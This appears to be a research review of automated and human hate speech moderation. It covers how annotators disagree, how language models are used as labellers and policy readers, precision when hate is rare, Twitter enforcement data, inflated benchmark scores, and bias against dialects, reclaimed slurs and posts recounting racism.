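In this simplified example, the allocation of seats decides the verdict, since the post counts as hateful whenever migrants hold more than six of the 12 seats. Members of real groups disagree more with each other. If 60% of migrants and 20% of other people would call the post hateful, the expected number of "hateful" votes from eight migrants and four other people is 8 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.6 out of 12, so the jury leans towards "not hateful".

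The main argument for juries is that someone has to choose openly how much each group's views count, whereas in a majority vote this depends implicitly on which annotators were recruited. The jury model also predicted individuals' ratings fairly well. On a scale from 0 to 4, its average error was 0.61, compared with 0.90 for a standard model. For Black annotators, the errors were 0.65 and 1.12. When 16 online moderators designed juries, the share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times the share of non-white annotators in the dataset, and about 14% of verdicts changed. This shows that the choice of jurors matters, but not that the new verdicts were better, because there was no agreed answer to compare them with.

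Gordon and colleagues raise several objections to their own method. A practitioner could deliberately pick racist jurors, the personal data could leak, and a company could blame the jury for a decision the company should defend. Modelling individuals partly addresses the concern that the method treats members of a group as all alike, but the practitioner still allocates jury seats by group.

For a platform with one rule to enforce, the 3–7 split is probably most useful as a sign that the guidelines don't cover insults quoted without comment. Policy staff can consider both readings, choose one and write it down for annotators to apply. Juries look better suited to communities that set their own standards, and soft labels to systems that send doubtful posts to human reviewers.

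### Involving communities earlier

Muhumuza and colleagues recommend having people targeted by hate speech label more posts, but point out that the work exposes these people to slurs and threats aimed at them. The researchers ask for fair pay, voluntary participation and mental-health support, and for care about who claims to speak for a community. They would also replace the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm.

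*Activating the Annotator* (2026) describes an experiment on how annotators' backgrounds, and being reminded of them, affect their labels. Annotators place posts on a five-point scale, write at least 50 words of explanation and rate how relevant their own identity or experience felt. A control group says nothing about identity until the labelling is over, which helps to separate the two effects. The researchers chose only posts that someone with experience of the targeted group would plausibly understand differently, so any effect they find should be larger than in ordinary data.

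*Artificial Intelligence, Extreme Speech, and the Challenges of Online Content Moderation* (Udupa, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) describes how AI4Dignity, a project at LMU Munich, chose its labels. Ethnographers, AI researchers and independent fact-checkers from Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya first discussed the definitions, then settled on three labels. "Derogatory" covers uncivil attacks, including those on politicians and the media, "exclusionary" covers calls to shut out vulnerable groups, and "dangerous" covers speech with a reasonable chance of triggering harm or violence. A platform could use these labels to leave up an insult to a minister while removing a call to expel a minority.

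The fact-checkers then submitted passages in their own languages, labelled them and marked the group under attack. A second fact-checker from the same country labelled half of the passages to measure agreement. Fact-checkers and developers were then to review the training data and the classifier's behaviour together, in a discussion led by regional specialists. Most dataset projects skip this review, so their annotators never find out how their labels affected the model.

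When the policy brief came out in 2021, the team had its definitions and a working labelling process in four countries, but it was still developing the classifier and had not yet shown that its approach improved detection. Fact-checkers know the local context and often face abuse themselves, but they may not belong to the groups under attack, and they are already busy. They also tend to see hate speech that accompanies false claims, which is only part of it. Udupa and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the partners is political, and call for safeguards against misuse. A government that picked friendly "community representatives" could use the same procedure against its critics.

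### When an LLM reads the policy or replaces the annotators

With policy-as-prompt, nobody has to merge ten opinions into a training label for the bus post, but the prompt's wording can affect the verdict. Palla and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, several versions of the same policy and 2,115 requests for music playlists that moderators had already labelled. The model was most accurate with a version that used sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one. With two other versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, it was right about 79% of the time each, but it gave different verdicts on some of the same requests.

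Two prompts can be equally accurate and still disagree on many posts. In 1,000 posts, two such prompts make about 210 mistakes each, and if none of the mistakes overlap, about 420 posts get different verdicts. A company that looked only at accuracy would think the prompts interchangeable. GPT-4o-mini is now several generations old, so the effect may be smaller in current models, though *Case as Judge* gave a similar warning in 2026.

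Prompts may also change the policy itself. Palla and colleagues worry that staff will come to prefer rules that a model can apply easily. "Remove any comparison of people to insects" is simpler to enforce than the same rule with an exception for people condemning the comparison, but it would remove posts that the company meant to protect.

An LLM can also label the training data for a small classifier that does the moderating. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared human and LLM labels for German TikTok comments about immigration. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 training comments for $316. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled 25,974 comments for $28, without anyone having to read thousands of hostile comments, and classifiers trained on its labels did better than those trained on the crowdworkers' labels.

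This is strong evidence that a company on a fixed budget should consider LLM labels. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 judged any particular comment better than a person would, because the classifiers trained on its labels had more than six times as many to learn from, and only one crowdworker had labelled each human training example. GPT-5.2's labels beat the human labels only when it answered the same two questions in turn as the crowdworkers. These were whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and whether it portrayed the group negatively. GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 comments as hostile using those questions and 7,847 using a single overall question.

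The questions also contain policy choices. For example, "negatively" covered blaming immigrants for social or economic problems, which a platform may well want to allow as political argument.

Choosing a model is a bit like choosing an annotator, except that one model's leanings affect every label. In the German study, the other LLM set-ups flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. Kath and colleagues cite research showing that some older models, such as Flan-T5, labelled too little as abusive and others, such as GPT-3.5, labelled too much, apparently because of how developers had trained them.

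People also supplied the answers that Hakimi and colleagues used to score the classifiers. Three or six crowdworkers labelled each of the 1,200 test comments, and the majority label counted as correct, though agreement among the crowdworkers was only moderate. An expert who labelled 120 of the comments without seeing the crowd's answers agreed with the majority on 88%. Mistakes in test data matter more than mistakes in training data because they determine which model and prompt look best. If the crowdworkers tend to miss the same kind of hate speech, a model that also misses it scores higher than one that catches it.

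The cause of a wrong decision is also harder to trace when a prompt has replaced the labelled examples. It may be the policy's wording, the model's interpretation of it, or the way the two interact. Palla and colleagues propose recording every change to the prompt and the reason for it, much as programmers do with code. Without such a record, a company that wrongly removed the bus post in March may be unable to find out which version of its rule the model was using.

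## How much hate speech can software catch alone, and what do reviewers add?

Even with a carefully written policy and carefully labeled examples, software has to find a few hateful posts among many harmless ones. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on one day in September 2022, averaged across eight languages. When hate speech is that rare, a classifier that correctly passes 99% of harmless posts can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags.

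### The arithmetic of rare posts

At that rate, a million posts contain 2,900 hateful ones and 997,100 that the rules allow. Suppose a classifier has 80% recall and a false positive rate of 1%, meaning it wrongly flags 1% of the allowed posts. It flags 2,320 hateful posts and 9,971 allowed ones, so its precision is 2,320 / 12,291, or about 19%. A platform that removed everything the classifier flagged would take down more than four allowed posts for each hateful one.

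In general, if π is the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate,

precision = *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the classifier can wrongly flag only one post for every nine it flags correctly. That allows about 258 wrongly flagged posts out of 997,100 harmless ones, a false positive rate of roughly 0.026%.

| False positive rate | Harmless posts flagged | Precision at 80% recall |
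|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 9,971 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 997 | 70% |
| 0.026% | 259 | 90% |

Most harmless posts are about everyday topics such as lunch or football, and a decent classifier passes nearly all of them. Most of its false positives come from posts that look hateful but aren't. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same day's tweets, found between 2.5 and 19 times as many offensive tweets as hateful ones, depending on the language. If the ratio is five, the million posts include 14,500 offensive ones, and a classifier that mistakes 1.8% of them for hate speech reaches the limit of 258 false positives on those posts alone.

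High accuracy again hides missed hate speech. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on 133 posts from Bluesky, a social network much like Twitter. The model was 97.7% accurate, but it found only one of the three hateful posts and wrongly flagged a satirical post that mocked Islamophobic reasoning. Three posts are far too few to measure recall, and the researchers sensibly kept a manual check. Of the 12 posts that the models flagged as hateful in the main search, the researchers rejected six and considered three more borderline.

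### One day on Twitter

Tonneau and colleagues started with all 375 million tweets and retweets posted in 24 hours, which other researchers had collected about ten minutes after each appeared. From these they drew 540,000 original tweets, covering eight languages and four countries where Twitter users mostly write in English. They chose two-thirds at random and, for the rest, favoured tweets that already had likes, replies or retweets.

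Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time, and the lead researcher checked every tweet that at least one of them had called hateful. To catch inattentive annotators, the team hid four known examples of hate speech, scams or adult content in each batch of 2,500 tweets, and annotators who missed any had to redo the batch.

The random sample of 240,000 tweets for the eight languages contained 706 hateful ones. In February 2023, five months after they appeared, the team checked which were still online. About 80% were, and 144 had gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts behind 61 of those 144. The other 83 had disappeared individually, and the users who posted them, rather than Twitter, may have deleted some of them.

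After adjusting for language and other characteristics, the team found that hateful tweets were only 0.2 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral ones, compared with 29 points for scam tweets and 17 points for adult content. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users in the sample who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of those who had not.

Even among the 60 tweets that threatened or called for violence, 12 were gone, again 20%. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful disappeared about as often as those that only one had, so ambiguity doesn't explain the low rate. These comparisons rest on few tweets, and the one for violent tweets could have missed a difference of up to about 15 percentage points. Still, if the company had dealt with the clearest cases first, the difference should have been large enough to see.

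Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022, partway through the five months. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the results mainly to the earlier moderation team, which had about a month to act before the sale. That seems reasonable, since moderators do most of their work soon after a post appears. But the figures reflect the work of software and people together, so an outsider can't tell whether the software missed these tweets or flagged them for reviewers who never reviewed them.

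### Poor verdicts, useful rankings

To find out what software could have done alone, the team tested the most popular open classifiers in each language, the commercial scoring service Perspective API, and GPT-5.1, a large language model OpenAI released three years after the tweets appeared.

They judged the classifiers by average precision, which averages a model's precision over every level of recall. A perfect ranking, with all the hateful tweets at the top, scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the share of tweets that are hateful. Perspective API did best in all eight languages, but its scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.31, with 0.11 in English. No threshold in any language gave both high precision and high recall.

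GPT-5.1, which gave a verdict on each tweet instead of a score, had high recall but very low precision. The test may have been somewhat unfair because GPT-5.1 saw each tweet without the conversation around it. Its short prompt also described hate speech as often including "subtle or implicit negativity", which is looser than the direct attacks the annotators were looking for. A prompt closer to the policy might have reduced the false positives, though probably not to one in 3,900.

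Offensive language caused the most mistakes. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest classifier scores, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful. Other mistakes came from tweets that quoted hate speech or made sense only in context. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues give the example of a tweet asking whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans". The bus post would probably get a high score for the same reason.

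Keyword searches are no better, even for the most explicit cases. The 2026 team searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases that call outright for killing members of a protected group. They read the 90 matches and found that only five were genuine.

The classifiers did much better at ranking. A random ranking of English tweets would have an average precision of about 0.002, so 0.11 is more than 50 times better than chance. Across the languages, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. The scores are therefore very useful to reviewers deciding what to read, even though they are useless as a rule for removing tweets.

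### What reviewers add

In the example of a million posts, the top 3.2% is 32,000 posts. About 1,450 of these are hateful, or one in 22, compared with one in 345 overall. If the platform removed all 32,000 automatically, its precision would be 4.5%.

Suppose that reviewers read the flagged posts, recognise 90% of the hateful ones and wrongly remove 2% of the others (invented figures). They take down 1,305 hateful posts and 611 innocent ones, so precision rises from 4.5% to 68%. As with the software, hateful posts are so rare that even a 2% error rate makes nearly a third of these removals mistakes. If three reviewers voted on each post and made their mistakes independently, they would remove only about 36 innocent posts, though in practice their mistakes would overlap. Even perfect reviewers could not remove the other 1,450 hateful posts, because they would never see them.

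Tonneau and colleagues simulated this arrangement for Twitter. They multiplied each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement (likes, replies, retweets and quotes in the first ten minutes), so that popular tweets moved up the queue, and reviewers worked down from the top. They assumed that each reviewer read 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day and that three reviewers read each tweet, which works out to about 267 tweets cleared per reviewer per day. They then measured the share of all engagement with hateful tweets that removal would prevent, using engagement as a proxy for exposure because they had no data on views.

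The study used the number of moderators per language that the company reported in 2023 and assumed that 31% of their work concerned hate speech. With that staffing, reviewers prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure across the six languages with reported figures. Almost all of the benefit was in English, French and German. The company had cut staff since 2022, so it may have been able to prevent more when the tweets were posted.

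The team then estimated the cost of doing better, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion:

| | Prevent 80% of exposure | Review 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---:|---:|
| English | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| All eight languages | 7.9% | 16.6% |

Preventing exposure to hate speech takes far less reading than finding nearly all hateful posts, because most hateful tweets reach almost nobody. Two-thirds had no engagement in the first ten minutes, and the top 11% accounted for 80% of the engagement. In *HateDay*, which used a broader definition of hate speech, Tonneau and colleagues calculated that reviewers would have to read at least 10% of all tweets to find more than 80% of the hateful ones. In English alone, that is 5.1 million tweets a day.

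### Is it a question of money?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. They point out that 1.3% of revenue is far less than the maximum fine of 10% of global turnover under the UK's Online Safety Act. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, the English figure falls to 0.4%.

Comparing the cost of reviewers with the maximum fine overstates the financial case for hiring them, because the cost recurs every year and a regulator may never impose the maximum. For Twitter, the reviewers would cost about $66 million a year (1.3% of revenue), and the maximum fine would be $508 million (10%). If fines were the only concern, paying for the reviewers would make sense only if the chance of a maximum fine in a given year were above 13%. Germany already had a law with fines of up to €50 million for platforms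 that systematically failed to remove illegal content, and the team found that hateful tweets in German disappeared no more often than those in other languages.

Better classifiers would also reduce the cost of human review. The simulation needed at least ten times as many moderators for Arabic as for German to reach similar results, partly because the classifiers rank Arabic tweets badly. Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech in all eight languages would cost around $400 million a year, not counting managers, training or offices.

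The simulation estimates how much hate speech a platform could put in front of reviewers, and its largest assumption is that they would remove all of it. It also doesn't count innocent tweets that they might remove. But the study's annotators, who had training and detailed guidelines, agreed only moderately with one another (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.50). If real reviewers caught 80% of the hateful engagement in front of them, a simulated prevented share of 80% would fall to 64%.

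The simulation ranks tweets partly by their engagement in the first ten minutes, then counts that same engagement as exposure that reviewers prevent. Real reviewers could prevent only later exposure. The estimate is therefore too optimistic unless early engagement predicts later engagement well and reviewers act fast.

Other limits could push the results either way. The study leaves out hateful images and videos, and its text comes from a single day, though the amount of hate speech may vary with the news. The human labels are also imperfect. The lead researcher rechecked only tweets that at least one of the three annotators had called hateful, so if a model flagged a hateful tweet that all three had missed, the flag would be counted as a false positive. Platforms can also use private models, user reports, account histories and whole conversations, which might make their rankings better than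 those in the simulation.

### Why benchmark scores run higher

Companies and researchers often report much better results than these. In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues tested the same kinds of models on three kinds of data. Average precision was 9.4% on random tweets, 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short posts that researchers wrote to test particular abilities. Under the study's definition, which also counted attacks on political groups (such as "Greens are vermin"), 0.7% of the tweets were hateful.

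Part of the gap arises because hateful content makes up a much larger share of HateCheck than of the real tweets. *To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) used the English version of HateCheck, in which 69% of the cases are hateful, so a random ranking would score about 69% there but only 0.7% on the tweets. Compared with chance, the models' 9.4% on real tweets is better than it looks, and their 87.2% on HateCheck is less impressive. For automatic removal, though, the 9.4% is the relevant figure.

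Benchmark posts also differ from real ones. A HateCheck case usually contains everything needed to judge it, while a real reply may be an incomplete thought. Benchmark makers and users also tend to discard the hardest posts. Paschalides and colleagues, for example, dropped posts without a majority label from two of their four datasets. In *HateDay*, models disproportionately missed hateful tweets on which the annotators had disagreed.

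Academic datasets also cover the wrong targets, with less hate speech about politics, and often about gender, than Twitter had. *HateDay* compared the mix of targets in each language's or country's datasets with the mix in its tweets, and found that models performed better when the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). The number of labelled examples had no detectable effect. Labelling more posts of the same kind may therefore help less than finding out whom people attack.

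Classifiers also learn the quirks of the dataset they train on. Paschalides and colleagues trained one on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter, and measured its macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives hateful and harmless posts equal weight. It scored at least 0.80 on other comments from the same dataset but 0.27 on HateCheck. Test posts written by AI also inflate scores. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that detectors did much worse on posts by people than on posts by language models.

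### Do newer models change the picture?

Models have improved since GPT-5.1, at least on benchmarks. Paschalides and colleagues gave two later OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, a written definition of hate speech and asked them to classify text without step-by-step reasoning. Sol scored a macro-F1 of 0.976 on the HateCheck benchmark, where 1 is perfect.

It did much worse on the real posts in HateXplain. Sol found 78% of the hateful posts, and 64% of the posts it flagged were hateful. Luna found 94%, but only 49% of the posts it flagged were hateful. When the models also had to separate offensive posts from normal ones, Sol called 42% of the offensive posts hateful. On that task, a simple classifier that had learned word patterns from the dataset's own labels did slightly better overall. Some of Sol's mistakes may be defensible readings, given how often the annotators disagreed.

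Sol's figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 20% of the posts that weren't hateful. It would surely make this mistake less often on ordinary posts, which are much easier than HateXplain's. If it made it at the same rate on a million ordinary posts, only about 1% of the posts it flagged would be hateful. So a platform can't convert a benchmark score into an error rate for its own posts, and has to test the model on a random sample of them.

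HateXplain may be a better guide to the posts a classifier ranks highest, many of which look hateful. If Sol reread the 32,000 posts in the earlier example and made errors at its HateXplain rates, it would keep about 7,100, of which 1,131 would be hateful, and discard 22% of the hateful posts in the queue. About one in six of the posts left for reviewers would be hateful, instead of one in 22. Sol's rereading would cost about $38 at the study's prices. On these assumptions, a newer model saves reviewers most of their reading but still makes far too many mistakes to remove posts alone.

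The evidence is mixed on whether a more detailed policy helps. Paschalides and colleagues ran seven cheaper models on four datasets, with and without each dataset's definition. Including the definition brought the models' verdicts closer to the human labels in eight of the 28 comparisons, moved them further away in eight, and made no clear difference in 12. The OpenAI models weren't part of this test, and they may follow definitions better.

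More context doesn't solve the problem either, at least for GPT-5.2. The PluRule test pairs a Reddit comment that broke a community's rule with one from the same discussion that apparently broke none. The model has to name the broken rule or answer that there isn't one, so it can score 50% by never flagging anything. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% when it saw only the comment. Its best score with the surrounding discussion and other context was 57.7%, and its score on hate speech rules was 53%. The pairs are hard, and some of the "compliant" comments may be violations that moderators overlooked. Even so, a gain of under three points is small if missing context is the main obstacle.

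Past decisions helped more. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, an inexpensive commercial model that chooses from a fixed list of answers, on sentences labelled under 41 of Facebook's hate speech policies. It was right on 29.4% of the sentences when given only the written policies, and on 51.6% when they added the five most similar sentences from a set with known labels. On PluRule, a similar change added about five points. Reviewers may therefore help with more than the post they are deciding on, because a record of their careful decisions can give a model examples of how a rule applies.

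None of these newer tests used a random sample of a platform's posts, so we can't tell from them how precise GPT-6 Sol would be on the tweets that GPT-5.1 did poorly on. Recent figures are available for Bluesky's live system, but they cover all kinds of harm, not just hate speech. Bluesky uses automation mainly for images and has people oversee certain other labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026), researchers reviewed posts that Bluesky had labelled and agreed that 83.7% were unsafe. The figure was 90.3% for automated labels, so it must have been below 83.7% for the others, probably because people get the harder categories. Precision was 90.9% for posts that started a conversation but only 71.5% for replies.

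Bluesky labelled posts with high precision but missed many harmful ones. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers judged 2.7% of random Bluesky posts to be unsafe, compared with 34.6% of unlabelled posts that resembled ones Bluesky had labelled.

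## Whose speech do automated systems misjudge?

An average error rate can hide large differences between groups of speakers. Suppose a classifier wrongly removes 1% of harmless posts overall, and a tenth of harmless posts are in a minority dialect. It could be removing 5.5% of the harmless posts in that dialect and only 0.5% of the rest.

### Six kinds of post

| Kind of post | Invented example |
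|---|---|
| Neutral mention of a group | "My gay cousin is getting married on Saturday." |
| Dialect | "Ain't nobody leaving this cookout hungry." |
| Reclaimed slur | "Queer and proud since 1998." |
| Quotation | "'Migrants are cockroaches.' Heard that on the bus this morning." |
| Counter-speech | "If you think Muslims don't belong here, you haven't met my neighbours." |
| Coded hate | "Funny how the bikes started vanishing when the asylum hostel opened." |

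Software tends to over-enforce against all of these except coded hate, which it tends to miss. Both mistakes happen largely because classifiers learn which words appear in posts labelled as hateful, and those words are a poor guide to a post's purpose.

The training data makes this worse. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that 85% of the sentences in the HateXplain dataset that contain neutral words for minority groups were labelled as hate speech. A model that treats "gay" as a sign of hate is usually right on data like that but usually wrong on a platform, where most people use the word without hostility, for example to mention a gay cousin.

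Quotation and counter-speech (replies that challenge hate speech) are hard to classify because they contain the attack they report or challenge. The words that reverse its meaning, such as "heard that" or "if you think", are too common for a classifier to give them much weight. The remark about the bikes is hard for the opposite reason, since it contains no word that a classifier could have learned to associate with hate speech.

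Models can learn that a rude word is sometimes harmless. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, cite a 2021 test in which four models judged harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. They attribute this to training data that contains plenty of harmless swearing but few reclaimed slurs. They also cite research in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than white nationalists. One likely reason is that drag queens trade mock insults, while white supremacists often avoid profanity, according to the ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism.

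### Five commercial services

Many smaller platforms buy moderation from another company instead of building it. Between March and August 2024, Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit. Roughly half the posts in the four English datasets they used were hateful. They measured how many harmless posts each service flagged and how many hateful ones it missed.

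The Civil Comments dataset contains mostly open hostility, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has many posts that imply a stereotype without stating it.

| Service | Civil Comments: harmless flagged | Civil Comments: hateful missed | SBIC: harmless flagged | SBIC: hateful missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
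| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Every service missed more hate when it was implied. Perspective's good results on Civil Comments deserve some suspicion, because Jigsaw also published that dataset.

Some errors come from the threshold rather than the model. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implied hate, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of harmless posts but missed 75.4% of hateful ones. It ranked posts much better than these error rates suggest. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random hateful post above a random harmless one, was 0.83, while random guessing would give 0.5. A customer could have caught many more hateful posts by lowering the threshold, but Hartmann and colleagues found that most of the services gave little guidance on how to set one.

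The team also compared results for posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people, and women. On Civil Comments, Amazon's service, OpenAI's service and Perspective all did worst on posts about LGBTQIA+ people and second worst on posts about Black people. Amazon's AUC was 0.85 and 0.86 for these groups, compared with 0.95 for women and 0.96 for disabled people. The order differed on ToxiGen for OpenAI's service, which did best on posts about disabled people and worst on posts about women. Google's service had the most extreme result. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen posts about Jewish people, including at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

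A service might do badly on one group because posts about that group are harder to classify. To rule this out, Hartmann and colleagues changed only the word for the group in about 35,000 sentences, for example swapping a minority identity for its majority counterpart. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score in every service. The effect for "gay" averaged 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to lift a harmless sentence from 0.50 to 0.74 and past many thresholds. Words for Latino people often lowered the score slightly, which may help explain why hate speech against them is missed.

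Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the mistakes. Neutral sentences that merely named a group made up between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of the false alarms, and counter-speech made up 6% to 9%. Implied hate made up about a fifth to a quarter of the misses. They thought the service was right and the dataset wrong in 2% to 13% of the supposed false alarms, depending on the service, so the published error rates are somewhat too high.

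The audit covers only English, and these services have changed since 2024, so it is better evidence of how such systems fail than of how often they fail today.

### Dialect

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Part of the bias came from the people who had labelled the tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told which dialect it was probably in.

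Older classifiers still in use have the same fault. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) tested a popular open model, toxic-bert, and found that it scored African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English. Ghimire argues that the greater harm comes from the apparently neutral threshold that people apply to the biased score. Two dialects with average scores of 0.10 and 0.18 could have almost identical removal rates at one threshold and very different rates at another.

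Large language models are trained on far more kinds of English, but the bias remains. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models and found that they favored standard English continuations even after a passage in African American English. Double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered this most strongly. The bias can also enter during training, when developers often use a reward model to score possible answers and teach the LLM what people prefer. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences an average of 4% less well on African American texts.

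Neither of those studies tested moderation, and a model that prefers standard English won't necessarily label other varieties hateful. The closest evidence is from *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which added signs of the speaker's linguistic identity to posts and found that this could reverse an LLM's judgment of whether a post was hateful. The share of reversals varied by ethnicity. Larger models changed their judgments less often, but a platform that screens everything with a small, cheap model won't get that benefit.

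### Reclaimed slurs

A reclaimed slur is one that the people it was used to attack now use about themselves with pride or affection. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested nine systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs that target Black people, gay people or women. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The systems were four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o, four models built for safety or moderation, and Perspective.

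About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses of slurs, so a system that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only when the prompt included definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use. The systems agreed poorly with the community labels, with a Cohen's kappa (similar to Fleiss' kappa) between −0.10 and 0.30. For the slur against Black people, the highest kappa was 0.04. As a group, models built for moderation did no better than general-purpose ones.

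Adding definitions improved some models, including GPT-4o, but made Llama 3 worse. ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, improved the most after Chance and Chang added a line to its policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A platform that made this change would restore some wrongly removed posts but also let through some real attacks.

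The models in this audit date from about 2024, and newer ones may well do better. But part of the problem is missing information about who wrote the post. The annotators labelled each post on the assumption that its author belonged to the group. A platform usually can't assume that, and the same sentence from an outsider may be an insult. A human reviewer who sees only the text would also have to guess.

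### Do language models agree with each other?

If different models classify a post differently, whether it stays up depends partly on which company the platform buys from. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences, built by inserting the names of 125 groups into the same set of phrases. On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service.

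Those averages exaggerate the disagreement because the systems use different scales, so a score of 0.6 can mean "remove" in one and "keep" in another. OpenAI's moderation service appeared to flag sentences that scored above 0.40, and Mistral's above 0.63. But some gaps are too large for differences in scale to explain. For sentences that praised Black people but used a slur for them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores of at least 0.86 and OpenAI's service gave 0.14 or less. Both sets of scores are defensible, Claude's if a platform assumes that outsiders wrote the posts and OpenAI's if it assumes that Black users did.

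Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the LLMs no definition of hate speech, so each model had to supply its own. Agreement appears higher among newer models given a full policy. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, researchers gave two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, Bluesky's labels, principles and detailed rules. On posts that Bluesky had already labelled, the models' agreement was 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and it was higher on the other posts. When they disagreed, often one called a post "rude" and the other called it safe. The model that chose "rude" tended to cite the definition of rudeness, while the other tended to cite the exceptions to it.

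That test covers every kind of harm, including a lot of sexual content, so agreement on slurs may be lower. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) hints at a weakness that models may share. People and models chose between pairs of posts containing slurs. When one slur was much more offensive than the other, several models chose the post with the worse slur at least 98% of the time. When both posts contained the same slur, so that only the rest of the text could distinguish them, models matched the person's choice in 49% to 60% of pairs. The task had no correct answer, but the models seem to have relied heavily on the slur.

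### People suppress the same posts

It would be natural to send these posts to a person. But people can make the same mistakes.

In a 2024 study, researchers collected posts in which users of a neighbourhood-based social network described their own experiences of racism. Five widely used moderation algorithms, including then-recent LLMs, disproportionately flagged these posts as toxic. Human users also disproportionately flagged them for removal. In a follow-up experiment, Black Americans who saw such posts suppressed thought worse of the community and of their own place in it.

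The people in the study were ordinary users, and trained reviewers may do better. But user flags help determine which posts reviewers see, so the bias can enter the queue before review begins.

Human reviewers can widen the gap between groups while reducing the number of mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that software wrongly flags 100 of 1,000 harmless posts recounting racism and 20 of 1,000 other harmless posts. Reviewers who share the software's bias wrongly confirm 40% of the flags in the first group and 20% in the second, so the platform removes 40 posts recounting racism and four others. The reviewers have prevented 76 of 120 wrongful removals, but posts recounting racism are now ten times as likely to be wrongly removed as other harmless posts, up from five times with the software alone.

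Reframing the platform's guidelines made people across the political spectrum less likely to suppress accounts of racism. Similarly, in the 2019 dialect study, one extra piece of information changed how annotators labelled the same tweet. Both remedies are inexpensive, and neither requires replacing the reviewers or the model. Platforms would need to test whether the effect lasts through a full shift of several hundred posts.

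### Languages and crises

Moderation can fail in a language because the platform has no working model for it, too few reviewers who read it, or nobody who knows what a phrase means in a particular place. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

BSR, a consultancy that Meta commissioned to review its enforcement during the May 2021 violence in Israel and the Palestinian territories, concluded in 2022 that Meta had removed too much content in Arabic and too little in Hebrew. Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so hateful Hebrew posts stayed up. Arabic speakers still had posts wrongly removed despite the classifier, and their posts could go to Arabic-speaking reviewers who didn't know the dialect.

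An earlier BSR assessment, in 2018, found that Facebook had not done enough to stop people using it to incite violence in Myanmar, where for many people Facebook was the internet. Amnesty International reported in 2023 that during the war in northern Ethiopia, Meta's systems failed to detect and respond properly to content targeting Tigrayans while its algorithms amplified it. A better classifier might have found more of these posts, but if no reviewer could read them, they would have sat in a queue while they spread. Staffing is also a problem outside war zones. In Tonneau and colleagues' simulation, Twitter's reviewers made little difference outside English, French and German.

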